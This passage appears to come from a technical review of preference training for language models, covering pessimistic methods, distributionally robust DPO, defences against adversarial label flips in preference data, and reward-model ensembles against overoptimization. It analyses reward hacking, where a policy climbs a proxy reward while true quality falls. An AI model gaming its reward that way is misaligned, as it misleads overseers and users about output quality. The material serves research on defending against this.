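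This theorem holds only in the *tabular* setting, where the learner keeps a separate entry for every prompt and response and learns nothing about one response from another. The bound also grows with √|X|·|A|, so it is meaningless for a language model because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. The required number of policies, L, is also impractically large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one prompt and 200-token responses, L would have to be about 14,500 at δ = 0.05. Barla and colleagues used two to four, and with four the probability bound for a single pair is 32%. They regard a guarantee that covers both general policy classes and data of unknown origin as the most important open problem.

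The algorithm they tested on language models differs from the theorem in other ways. They gave ties a constant weight, although the theory sets a separate weight for each pair, and took the minimum at each token instead of over whole responses. Sampling exactly from the policy in the theorem requires generating responses and rejecting most of them. After several passes through the data, almost no response was accepted, and evaluating one model on an A100 processor took about 80 hours instead of 1.25. They prove that the token-level version is at least as pessimistic, but their bound for it contains an error term, and they do not show that this term shrinks with more data.

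Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won after its best number of passes through the data.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
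| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO's win rate, unlike DPO's, rose and then levelled off, as long as the ensemble had at least three members for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. On the smaller models, larger ensembles did worse because each member was trained on less data. Barla and colleagues call the performance on the 34-billion-parameter model convincing but give no win rate.

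These are good results for a simple method, but every experiment used a single random seed, so the margins of error cover only variation between prompts. The theorem does not apply to these models, so the evidence for PEPO at this scale is entirely experimental. PEPO also outputs a combination of several policies rather than a single network, which means developers cannot use it as the starting point for further training.

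### An exact optimum

The χPO theorem describes the policy that exactly minimises the training loss. Real training stops after a limited number of gradient steps, so the deployed policy may differ from the one in the theorem.

For the version with a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues prove a bound that allows for imperfect policy training. If the trained policy falls 0.05 short of the maximum of its objective, the bound on lost reward grows by a constant multiple of 0.05. This penalty is mild, but developers can't measure the shortfall without knowing the maximum. The reward model must still be the exact best fit to the comparisons for the bound to hold.

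Moving closer to the optimum may not improve the model. In the summarisation experiment with β = 0.05, stopping χPO after the first pass would have produced a better model, but the theorem does not cover the policy at that point.

### When DPO and reward-based training agree

χPO and PEPO both build on DPO's claim to reach the same policy as reward-based training without a separate reward model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this equivalence depends on the reference policy. For a preferred response a₊ and a rejected response a₋, the optimal policy π\* under a KL penalty satisfies

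log[π\*(a₊)/π\*(a₋)] = log[π_ref(a₊)/π_ref(a₋)] + [r\*(a₊) − r\*(a₋)]/β

Suppose that β = 0.1 and the preferred response's reward is one point higher, so the last term is 10. If the reference policy makes the rejected response e¹⁵ times as likely as the preferred one, the optimal policy still makes it e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, which is the correct compromise between reward and penalty. DPO's loss, however, keeps falling as the policy shifts towards the preferred response. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have the same objective if and only if the optimal policy favours the preferred response in every pair.

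The "only if" part is doubtful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. If many people judge the same pair and 73% choose a₊, the average DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference is about 1, which gives the same policy as reward-based training. The two methods diverge in Yang and colleagues' analysis because each pair has only one label, which the loss treats as certain. The loss then keeps falling however large the reward difference gets, even for pairs that meet the paper's condition. A reward model fitted without limits to the same labels would have the same problem.

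In their measurements of how often a reference policy disagrees with the labels, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference policy's log ratio had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the log ratio determined the result in almost every case. An average of 0.20 implies a reward difference of 0.02, at which people would choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were therefore probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. With a difference of one point, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition if the log ratios are roughly normally distributed.

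A good model can still produce a violation. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a longer answer usually has a lower probability than a shorter one, even if the model writes good long answers.

A bad reference policy seems to harm DPO. Yang and colleagues trained the Llama model to imitate rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then used the remaining comparisons for preference training. They compared DPO with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. When training started from the original model, DPO scored 25.1% and CPO 26.6%, but a different AI judge was used, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

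Yang and colleagues also propose a variant, E-CPOC, whose theorem assumes approximate realizability and an approximate optimum rather than exact ones. They tested only CPO and left experiments on E-CPOC for later work.

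## Uncertainty sets for noisy labels and shifted data

Pessimistic methods guard against errors in the learned reward, but their theorems assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that future users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) allows for errors in the data as well.

### Three balls around the data

DRO replaces the average DPO loss with a worst-case average:

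min over π, max over P in B(ρ) of E_P[loss of π]

B(ρ) is a *ball*, the set of all distributions of comparisons within distance ρ of the observed one, and ρ is its *radius*. When ρ = 0, the training objective is that of ordinary DPO. One can picture an adversary who picks P from the ball to hurt the policy. The choice of distance measure matters as much as the radius because it determines which errors the adversary can use.

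Three distances are common:

- The KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as P gives any weight to a comparison that nobody collected. A KL ball of any size therefore contains only reweightings of the data.
- The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Such a ball reaches uncollected comparisons if they resemble collected ones.
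- A total-variation ball lets the adversary move a fraction ρ of the probability anywhere.

Suppose there are four possible comparisons, A, B, C and D. People collected A, B and C but never D, whose prompt is a rewording of B's. D is at distance 0.5 from B, and all other pairs are 2 apart. The table shows the worst distribution in each ball for ρ = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | D | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
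| Loss of the policy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | |
| Observed data | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0.45 |
| KL | 33% | 29% | 38% | 0% | 0.59 |
| Wasserstein | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Total variation | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.73 |

The average losses are not comparable, because a radius of 0.1 means something different for each distance. The most important column is D, where the policy does worst. The KL adversary can't move any probability there. The Wasserstein adversary moves 20% of the probability there from B, because B is close to D. If D were also 2 away from B, the same budget would move only 5%. The total-variation adversary moves 10% to D, and would do so however little D resembled the data.

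### Reweighting the whole dataset

Xu and colleagues built DPO variants on the first two balls. Their KL version weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so the comparisons with the highest loss count most. The temperature τ replaces the radius. In the example, τ = 0.74 reproduces the KL row.

The Wasserstein version can't search all nearby comparisons, so it adds a penalty to the DPO loss equal to ρ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the comparison's numerical representation. This discourages policies whose loss changes sharply when the input changes slightly. The penalty approximates the true worst case if the radius shrinks like 1/√n.

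Their bound limits the distance between the trained parameters and the robust optimum, meaning the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss. It holds only if the responses' features vary by at least λ in every direction under every distribution in the ball. With β = 0.1, parameter vectors of length at most 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Wasserstein bound requires about 4.3 trillion comparisons to bring that distance down to 0.1.

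In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then scored it on preferences that gave increasing weight to anger. DPO's score fell sharply, while both robust versions stayed stable. On a public leaderboard, the KL version raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction-following score from 62% to 72–75% and its mathematics score from 3% to 22–24%. The DPO baseline was probably weak, because Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO, on data labelled by the same reward model, and it scored 75% and 20%.

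Mandal and colleagues chose total variation to protect against shifts in prompts. Their ball includes prompts outside the data, but the algorithm does not search for them. For each small batch of comparisons, it finds the worst weights within ρ of equal weights, then takes a gradient step using them. In the example, it would move 10% from A to C instead of D, giving a loss of 0.53 instead of 0.73.

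Their robust DPO raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer on MT-Bench, a dataset it had not trained on, from 61.1% to 64.4%. Accuracy also rose on held-out data from the training distribution, from 60.9% to as much as 64.5%. Protection against shifts should normally reduce accuracy slightly on that distribution, so the reweighting may help for some other reason, such as focusing on difficult comparisons.

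### Doubting only the labels

Reweighting is a poor defence against wrong labels. A policy that has learned the right preferences has a high loss on a mislabelled comparison, so the KL adversary gives that comparison more weight. Other methods keep the prompts and responses fixed and let the adversary change the labels.

For a single pair this gives a simple formula. Let M be the implicit reward difference between the preferred response and the rejected one. If the adversary may flip the label with probability up to ρ, the worst-case loss is

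−log σ(M) + ρ · max(M, 0)

Ordinary DPO on one label keeps pushing M towards infinity. Jian and Yang show that the extra term stops it at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). The radius ρ is therefore an assumed error rate. With ρ = 0.05, M stops at 2.9, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the preferred response 95% of the time.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* extends the same formula to rankings of several responses. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, but finding the worst one doesn't require checking them all, because it always orders the responses from the lowest current score to the highest.

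In one severe test in that paper, every training ranking had a worse response promoted to first place. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model's ranking agrees fully with the correct one and 0 if the two are unrelated. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.04 with DPO, 0.10 with ordinary listwise training and 0.15 with the robust version. The KL and total-variation methods did worse than DPO, at −0.02 and −0.06, but they beat it on this model when the corruption only swapped responses of nearly equal quality.

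*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of people who prefer one response, q, instead of a single label. Its method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary shift q by up to √(ρ·q(1 − q)). Suppose 70% of people prefer response a, and ρ = 0.1. The adversary can lower the share to 55.5%, which reduces the best reward difference from 0.85 to 0.22. If the share is between about 35% and 65%, the adversary can reach an even split, so the best reward difference is zero and DPO-PRO learns no preference between the two responses.

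The method also reduces exactly to DPO when each pair has only one label, as in many preference datasets, because q is then 0 or 1 and the permitted shift is zero. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing q = 1 with a slightly smaller number, which brings back an assumed error rate.

The gains were modest on general chat data. GPT-4o-mini judged the best DPO-PRO setting better than the dataset's preferred responses in 43.2% of comparisons when labels were clean, against 43.8% for DPO. With 60% of the preference signal reversed, the figures were 29.0% for DPO-PRO and 27.0% for DPO. The differences were larger on a second task, writing reward functions for a public health programme. DPO-PRO scored 35.3% against DPO's 55.0% with clean labels, and 63.9% against 45.0% with 30% noise. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the 29-point rise in DPO-PRO's score, so the results may vary a great deal between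 runs.

### A limited number of flipped labels

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than random mistakes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defines its uncertainty set as all datasets that differ from the correct one in at most K labels.

Their theory covers log-linear policies, the simple fixed-feature class that Xu and colleagues also assume. For these policies, flipping a label shifts the gradient of that comparison's loss by β·v, where v is the difference between the two responses' features. The length of this shift does not depend on the policy's current parameters or on which label is correct, so a developer can compute it before training and see where a flip would do the most harm. *Trim-K* drops the K most sensitive comparisons, and a softer version keeps them with small weights.

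Dropping data also has a drawback. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and the attacker can flip the labels of 1,000. Flipping a label shifts the gradient by 1.8 for 1,000 of the comparisons and by 0.2 for the other 9,000.

| | Largest shift in the average gradient |
|---|---|
| DPO without a defence | 0.18 |
| Trim-K, from the attack | 0.02 |
| Trim-K, from dropping good data (explicit bound) | 0.20 |

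Trimming removes most of the attacker's influence, but the total bound, 0.22, is worse than for DPO with no defence. The total bound is worse for every dataset, because the explicit bound on the error introduced by trimming always includes the sum of the K largest shifts, which is the most the attacker could achieve against plain DPO. The actual error from trimming may be much smaller, but the evidence for that is experimental.

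Yang, Xu and Lai trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons and flipped 30% of the labels. When they flipped the most sensitive comparisons, Trim-K reduced the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. Trimming helped less against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, lowering the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when both DPO and Trim-K used an extra penalty on parameter changes.

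The developer must also supply K. If K is lower than the true number of flipped labels, the guarantee fails, and if it is much higher, training discards useful data. Even a perfect defence would only recover the policy that DPO learns from correct labels, and that policy can still be overoptimized.

### Groups, prompts and labels together

Real shifts may affect several parts of the data at once. TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, uses a separate radius for each of three:

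1. The adversary may change the proportions of user groups in the data.
2. Within each group, it may alter the prompts. The algorithm imitates this by nudging each prompt's embedding, its numerical representation, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It may flip each label with a limited probability, as in the formula above.

Separate radii for label noise and data shift avoid some of the conservatism of a single large uncertainty ball, much as the structured singular value does in control engineering. A developer who trusts the labels but expects new user groups can set the label radius to zero.

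Jian and Yang tested a 0.5-billion-parameter model under all three shifts at once. TPO picked the preferred response in 85.3% of pairs, compared with 82.6% for DPO and 84.2% for the Wasserstein method. In the worst group, TPO scored 79.9%, DPO 76.4% and the Wasserstein method 78.8%. A method designed for random flips did best when they randomly flipped training labels, while TPO did best when an attacker flipped many of the clearest preferences.

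TPO keeps the response pairs fixed because they are already in the dataset. That is reasonable for a method meant to rank given responses under new conditions, but overoptimization begins when the policy generates responses unlike those in the data. Changing the groups, prompts or labels cannot represent that shift. DPO-PRO, Trim-K and the listwise method also keep the responses fixed.

### From a robust loss to a good policy

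The theorems also measure success in different ways.

| Method | What the adversary may change | What the theory establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein and KL DPO | The whole distribution of comparisons | Distance to the robust optimum |
| Total-variation DPO | The mix of prompts | Excess worst-case loss |
| DPO-PRO | Label probabilities | An exact formula for the worst case |
| Listwise DRO | Rankings | Excess worst-case loss |
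| Trim-K | Up to K labels | Distance to DPO on clean labels |
| TPO | Groups, prompts and labels | Distance to the robust optimum |

None of these results concerns the true reward of the trained policy, which can rank the given pairs well and still generate bad responses.

A bound on true reward is possible for noisy labels. Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *SquareχPO*, start from χPO and keep its penalty, but replace the logarithmic loss with the squared error of the predicted preference probability. The logarithmic loss on one wrong label can be arbitrarily large, while the squared error never exceeds 1. They assume that each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary bad source. For a suitable β, their bound on the loss of true reward is, up to a constant factor,

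κ · ( √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α )

where κ = e^(2R)·(V/R)·√C\*, with R, V and C\* as in the theorem for χPO. The first term shrinks with more data, but the second does not. With R = 1, V = 2 and C\* = 10, κ is about 47. Even if the constant factor is 1, the second term alone exceeds the reward's whole range unless fewer than one label in 2,000 is bad.

Random flips at a known rate do less harm, because the algorithm can correct for them on average. If 30% of labels flip at random, the correction multiplies the first term by 2.5, and it takes 6.25 times as much data to restore the original bound. The √α floor appears when the way the labels were corrupted is unknown.

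### Why developers tune the radius

If the only problem is a limited number of comparisons, developers can use sampling theory to estimate a radius. More data bring the observed distribution closer to the one it was drawn from, so the ball can shrink. But developers can't learn from the training set how much next year's users will differ from this year's, and collecting repeated labels from the same people doesn't expose their shared mistakes. Developers therefore try several radii and keep the one that scores best on a test set.

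The best radius ρ varies a lot. When Mandal and colleagues trained reward models with different radii, the average score on RewardBench was 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, a gain within the margin of error. The score fell to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1.0. At ρ = 1.0 the ball contains every distribution, so each step trains on the single worst comparison in its batch. Their robust DPO did best at 0.4 on one new dataset and at 0.8 on another. In the severe test of the listwise method, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.10 cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.15 to 0.08, below ordinary listwise training. The paper lists the need to tune ρ as a limitation.

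The KL method fixes τ rather than the radius in the theorem, so the radius changes as the losses change during training. Xu and colleagues used τ = 0.005 in one of their leaderboard runs. At that value, their formula gives one comparison about 22,000 times the weight of another if their losses differ by 0.05.

Tuning the radius is a sensible way to build a model, but it changes what the guarantee means. Good performance on a test set does not establish that the conditions of deployment lie inside the ball.

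### Ensembles of reward models

Training several reward models and treating each as possibly correct also gives an uncertainty set, without the need to choose a distance. Scoring a response by the lowest reward in the ensemble is then a form of pessimism. Subtracting the standard deviation of the rewards from their average is a milder form. As in PEPO's ensemble of policies, disagreement between the models indicates which responses the data cover poorly.

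Coste and colleagues (2023) argued from experiments with synthetic labels that such ensembles effectively mitigate overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more qualified conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. Comparisons do not fix the absolute level of a reward, so the researchers had to push all the models towards a common zero to make the lowest score in an ensemble meaningful.

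All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed once optimization began. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining picked different responses more than half the time. Ensembles of five models beat single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those whose members differed only in later training. Taking the minimum of the members' scores worked less well than taking the average, the median or the average minus the standard deviation.

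Some failures persisted in every ensemble. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every reward model scored these outputs too high, so even the lowest score was too high. The true reward was therefore outside the set, and the first step of the pessimism proof failed.

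Varied pretraining also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, in which the members share one network and differ only in a final layer or a small adapter. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining, these members probably share more errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. If k models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of c, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as

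k / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

independent models would. With c = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than 2.

They also bound the effect on best-of-n sampling when the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses. Ignoring errors that affect all responses to a prompt equally, a single model overestimates the quality of the chosen response by at most 3.0 on average. Using five models with independent errors lowers this limit to 1.4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.4, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot lower it below 2.1.

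Disagreement within the ensemble reveals only the errors that differ between members. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better, so no one can detect the error by looking at the scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using several language models' combined judgement of its solutions as the reward. Under heavy optimization, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as also happened with a single judge. The ensemble made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy.

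The researchers could see the collapse because mathematics problems have known answers. For most tasks the outside measure of quality is itself noisy, and Afrin and Shihab show that this noise is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem, because comparing the two sets of estimated errors cancels the noise. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

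## How much performance worst-case training gives up

A method that scores each response by its lowest plausible reward will underrate some good responses, which could reduce quality. In control engineering, Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on the performance lost to robustness. Preference training has no comparable result, and the experimental results are mixed. In one 2026 benchmark, a worst-case method did worse than training with no protection. In two 2025 studies, pessimistic training matched or beat tuned alternatives. The methods differ in which rewards the adversary may choose and in what they compare the policy with.

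### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues train against their uncertainty set in two ways. The set limits the ℓ1 distance from the learned scores r̂, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all responses to a prompt, to at most δ. An adversary can therefore apply the whole change to one response's score or spread it over several.

Standard DRO maximises worst-case *value*, the policy's lowest average reward over the uncertainty set. Distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO) instead minimises worst-case *regret*, the policy's largest average shortfall from the best response under the same reward. If the adversary lowers every score equally, every policy's value falls but its regret stays the same.

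Both quantities have closed forms. Write πᵢ for the probability of response i and π·r̂ for the policy's average learned reward. Then

worst-case value = π·r̂ − δ · max πᵢ

worst-case regret = δ + max(r̂ᵢ − δ·πᵢ) − π·r̂

The adversary reduces value by subtracting its whole budget from the score of the policy's most frequent response. It increases regret by adding the budget to the score of a high-scoring response that the policy seldom gives.

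### An example with three responses

Let the learned rewards be 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and let δ = 1. The policy with the best worst-case value always divides its probability equally among the top few responses, so there are only three candidates:

- The top response alone gives 1.0 − 1 = 0.
- The top two give 0.9 − 1/2 = 0.4.
- All three give 0.6 − 1/3 = 0.27.

The best policy is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0). It ignores the fact that the first response scores higher than the second.

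To minimise regret, the policy must lower the largest r̂ᵢ − πᵢ, which it does by making this quantity equal for the first two responses: 1.0 − π₁ = 0.8 − π₂. Since the probabilities add up to one, π₁ = 0.6 and π₂ = 0.4, and both sides equal 0.4. For the third response, the quantity is already lower, at 0, so that response gets no probability. The resulting policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0), with a worst-case regret of 1 + 0.4 − 0.92 = 0.48. Moving probability between the first two responses in either direction would raise the maximum by more than it could add to the learned reward.

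| Policy | Average learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top response | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Least worst-case regret | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

At this budget the two robust policies are close, but at other budgets they can be far apart.

| Budget δ | Value policy | Its learned reward | Regret policy | Its learned reward |
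|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.98 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.92 |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.60 | (0.53, 0.43, 0.03) | 0.88 |
| 10 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.60 | (0.37, 0.35, 0.27) | 0.66 |

Both policies always give the top response as the budget goes to zero, and approach giving all three equally often as it goes to infinity. In between, the value policy jumps from one equal split to the next, while the regret policy shifts gradually and gives higher-ranked responses more often. If the learned rewards are exactly right and δ = 2, caution lowers the value policy's reward by 0.40 and the regret policy's by 0.12.

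Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as the learned reward, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy at every budget. But when the ranking is right, always giving the top response does at least as well as either policy, so no protection is needed. If the true rewards of the first two responses are swapped, the value policy earns 0.90 at δ = 1 and the regret policy earns 0.88. The theorem shows that regret training gives up less reward when caution is unnecessary, but not that it protects better when the reward model has the order wrong.

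### The benchmark

A language model has far too many possible responses to apply these formulas directly, so Wang and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt. They add a bonus to the learned reward of responses that score well but that the policy rarely produces. Their best variant spreads the bonus smoothly over the 16 responses and increases the budget with the KL divergence from the initial policy.

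The experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy reward model, with 184 million parameters, was trained on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold model and matched the gold model's preferences on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. Each run had 300 updates and no KL penalty, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The unprotected baselines were PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, while PPO trains a second network to predict the reward.

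The table shows each method's largest improvement in gold reward over the initial model, along with the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
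| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Standard DRO (value) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Standard DRO seems to have scored low because it favoured responses the proxy overrated. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to excessive pessimism, but an overcautious method should change the model little and gain little proxy reward. The other columns show that standard DRO, at its peak, had gained more proxy reward than PPO and had moved as far from the initial model as the best regret method.

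A further experiment also suggests that excessive caution is not the problem. When the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the gold rewards of all the methods moved closer together. Excessive caution should have reduced performance most in this case, because the learned reward was nearly right.

The switch from value to regret doesn't explain the whole gain, since the simpler regret variant did worse than both unprotected baselines. The winning variant was tuned over 20 combinations of settings, and the paper doesn't describe a similar search for standard DRO. None of the methods used a KL penalty, the usual protection, so the benchmark doesn't show whether regret training beats a well-tuned penalty.

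### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model before they train the policy. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

J_r(best-of-n under r) − J_r(π_ref) + λ · loss(r)

In each round, the current policy is best-of-n sampling with the reward model r. Fine-tuning r then lowers the scores of the responses this policy picks, relative to the scores of the reference policy's responses, as far as the comparisons allow. Liu and colleagues start from a similar game, but with a KL penalty.

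The main test used the same summarisation dataset and 1-billion-parameter model as the χPO experiment. Another language model compared the summaries with human ones. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The results with PPO tell us more about the cost of caution:

| Win rate against human summaries (%) | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2 | 7.2 |
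| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Without a KL penalty, the model was useful only when trained with pessimism. Pessimism alone scored 0.6 points higher than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, which is too little to mean much. Using both scored about four points lower than using either one alone.

The policy trained on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary method with a penalty. A good policy can therefore lie far outside the region that a KL penalty normally allows. This fits the earlier finding that KL divergence is a poor measure of reward error.

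PET did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Its continuations were on average 98.3% likely to be positive, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. The same model labelled the training comparisons and scored the results, so the training labels were based on the same measure as the test.

A theorem also guarantees that, if the class of reward models contains the true reward, best-of-n sampling with PET's pessimistic reward competes with any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. Best-of-64 sampling can't make any response more than 64 times as likely as before, which already limits the damage from a bad reward model. PPO without a KL penalty has no such limit, and the theorem does not apply to it, so the evidence for the 40.8% result is purely experimental.

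### Pessimism without a reward

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that every response has a score. It instead uses a *preference model*, which takes two responses and returns the probability that people choose the first. Preferences can then be circular, with people preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The policy plays against an opponent that also generates responses, and an adversary picks the preference model least favourable to the policy among those that fit the data almost as well as the best one.

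In the obvious version of this game, pessimism can lead the policy to give untested responses. Suppose response a always beats b in the data and nobody has compared c with anything. If the policy always answers a, the opponent can answer c and the adversary can declare that c always wins, so the worst-case win rate is zero. The policy does best by answering a half the time and c half the time, which raises its worst-case win rate to 25%. If a in fact always beats c, this policy loses 75% of the time to one that always answers a.

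Gupta and colleagues solve the problem by allowing the opponent only responses that the data cover. Always answering a is then optimal and wins at least half the time. In general, against any covered policy, the trained policy's win rate is at least

½ − 2√(C·ε)

where C limits how far a covered policy may depart from the data and ε is how much the plausible preference models disagree, on average, about pairs like those in the data. The bound is weak unless the disagreement is tiny. With C = 4, which admits any policy that at most doubles each response's probability, and ε = 0.01, it guarantees a win rate of only 10%.

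The practical algorithms are P3O, which uses a preference model, and PRPO, which uses a reward model. Both replace the opponent with an average of the policy's earlier versions. This replacement gives an upper bound on the intended objective instead of a lower one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these algorithms.

Gupta and colleagues tested two pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter model and on helpful dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter one, using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Although they tried seven KL penalties between 0.00001 and 10 for the competing methods, DPO and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, levelled off below P3O and PRPO on both tasks. REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods on its own learned reward but lower with the judge, so in this case giving up some learned reward improved the result.

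The exception was Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. The judge preferred its dialogue responses, which were 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO and often formatted as lists. With instructions to avoid verbose answers, the judge clearly preferred P3O and PRPO. On summarisation, the judge's instructions specified "very short" summaries, and the pessimistic methods produced shorter ones than their competitors. The size of the advantage therefore depends partly on how the judge scores length.

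### Set, size and baseline

The uncertainty set in Wang and colleagues' benchmark does not depend on how much data supports each score. The adversary can subtract its whole budget from the score of a response that thousands of people preferred, as long as the policy gives that response often. The sets behind PET and P3O contain rewards or preferences that fit the comparisons, so the adversary can do damage mainly where data are scarce. The 0.79 for standard DRO is therefore evidence against the set used in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but only weak evidence against pessimism in general.

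The size of the set also matters, and all three groups had to choose it. Gupta and colleagues tried seven strengths of the penalty that keeps the adversary's model close to the fitted one.

Changing the baseline changes the best policy even if the set of rewards stays the same. In the three-response example with δ = 1, suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. No policy has a positive worst-case gain over it, so the reference policy is optimal by this measure. Regret instead uses the best response under each reward as the baseline, and minimising it gives (0.6, 0.4, 0).

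Regret training can also bring back the problem that pessimism was meant to solve, by making the guarantee depend on how well the data covers policies other than the best one. Wang and colleagues analyse a second set of rewards, which allows larger errors on responses that are rare in the data. For standard DRO, the bound on lost reward is 2ε times a coverage coefficient of the best policy, where ε is the size of the set. For regret training, the coefficient also depends on every rival policy that would be best under some reward in the set.

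Suppose the best response makes up half the data, a rival response makes up a thousandth, and ε = 0.01. The bound for standard DRO is 0.04, while the bound for regret training is 20 if some reward in the set makes the rival the best response. Regret training has to guard against missing a good rare response, so its bound no longer depends on a single policy, which was the property that made pessimism attractive. But its bound can be smaller than standard DRO's when the plausible rivals resemble the best policy. Testing both objectives on the same data-based set would show which effect is larger in practice.

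### The same formula with opposite signs

Suppose a reward model returns a probability distribution over a response's reward instead of one number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single number to use in its place in training with a KL penalty of weight β. They do it in two ways and get the same formula with opposite signs:

r̃ = ±β · log E[exp(±r/β)]

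The plus sign comes from a Bayesian argument, which treats exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. The minus sign comes from an adversary who may replace the distribution with a worse one but pays β times the KL divergence between them. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

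r̃ = μ ± σ²/(2β)

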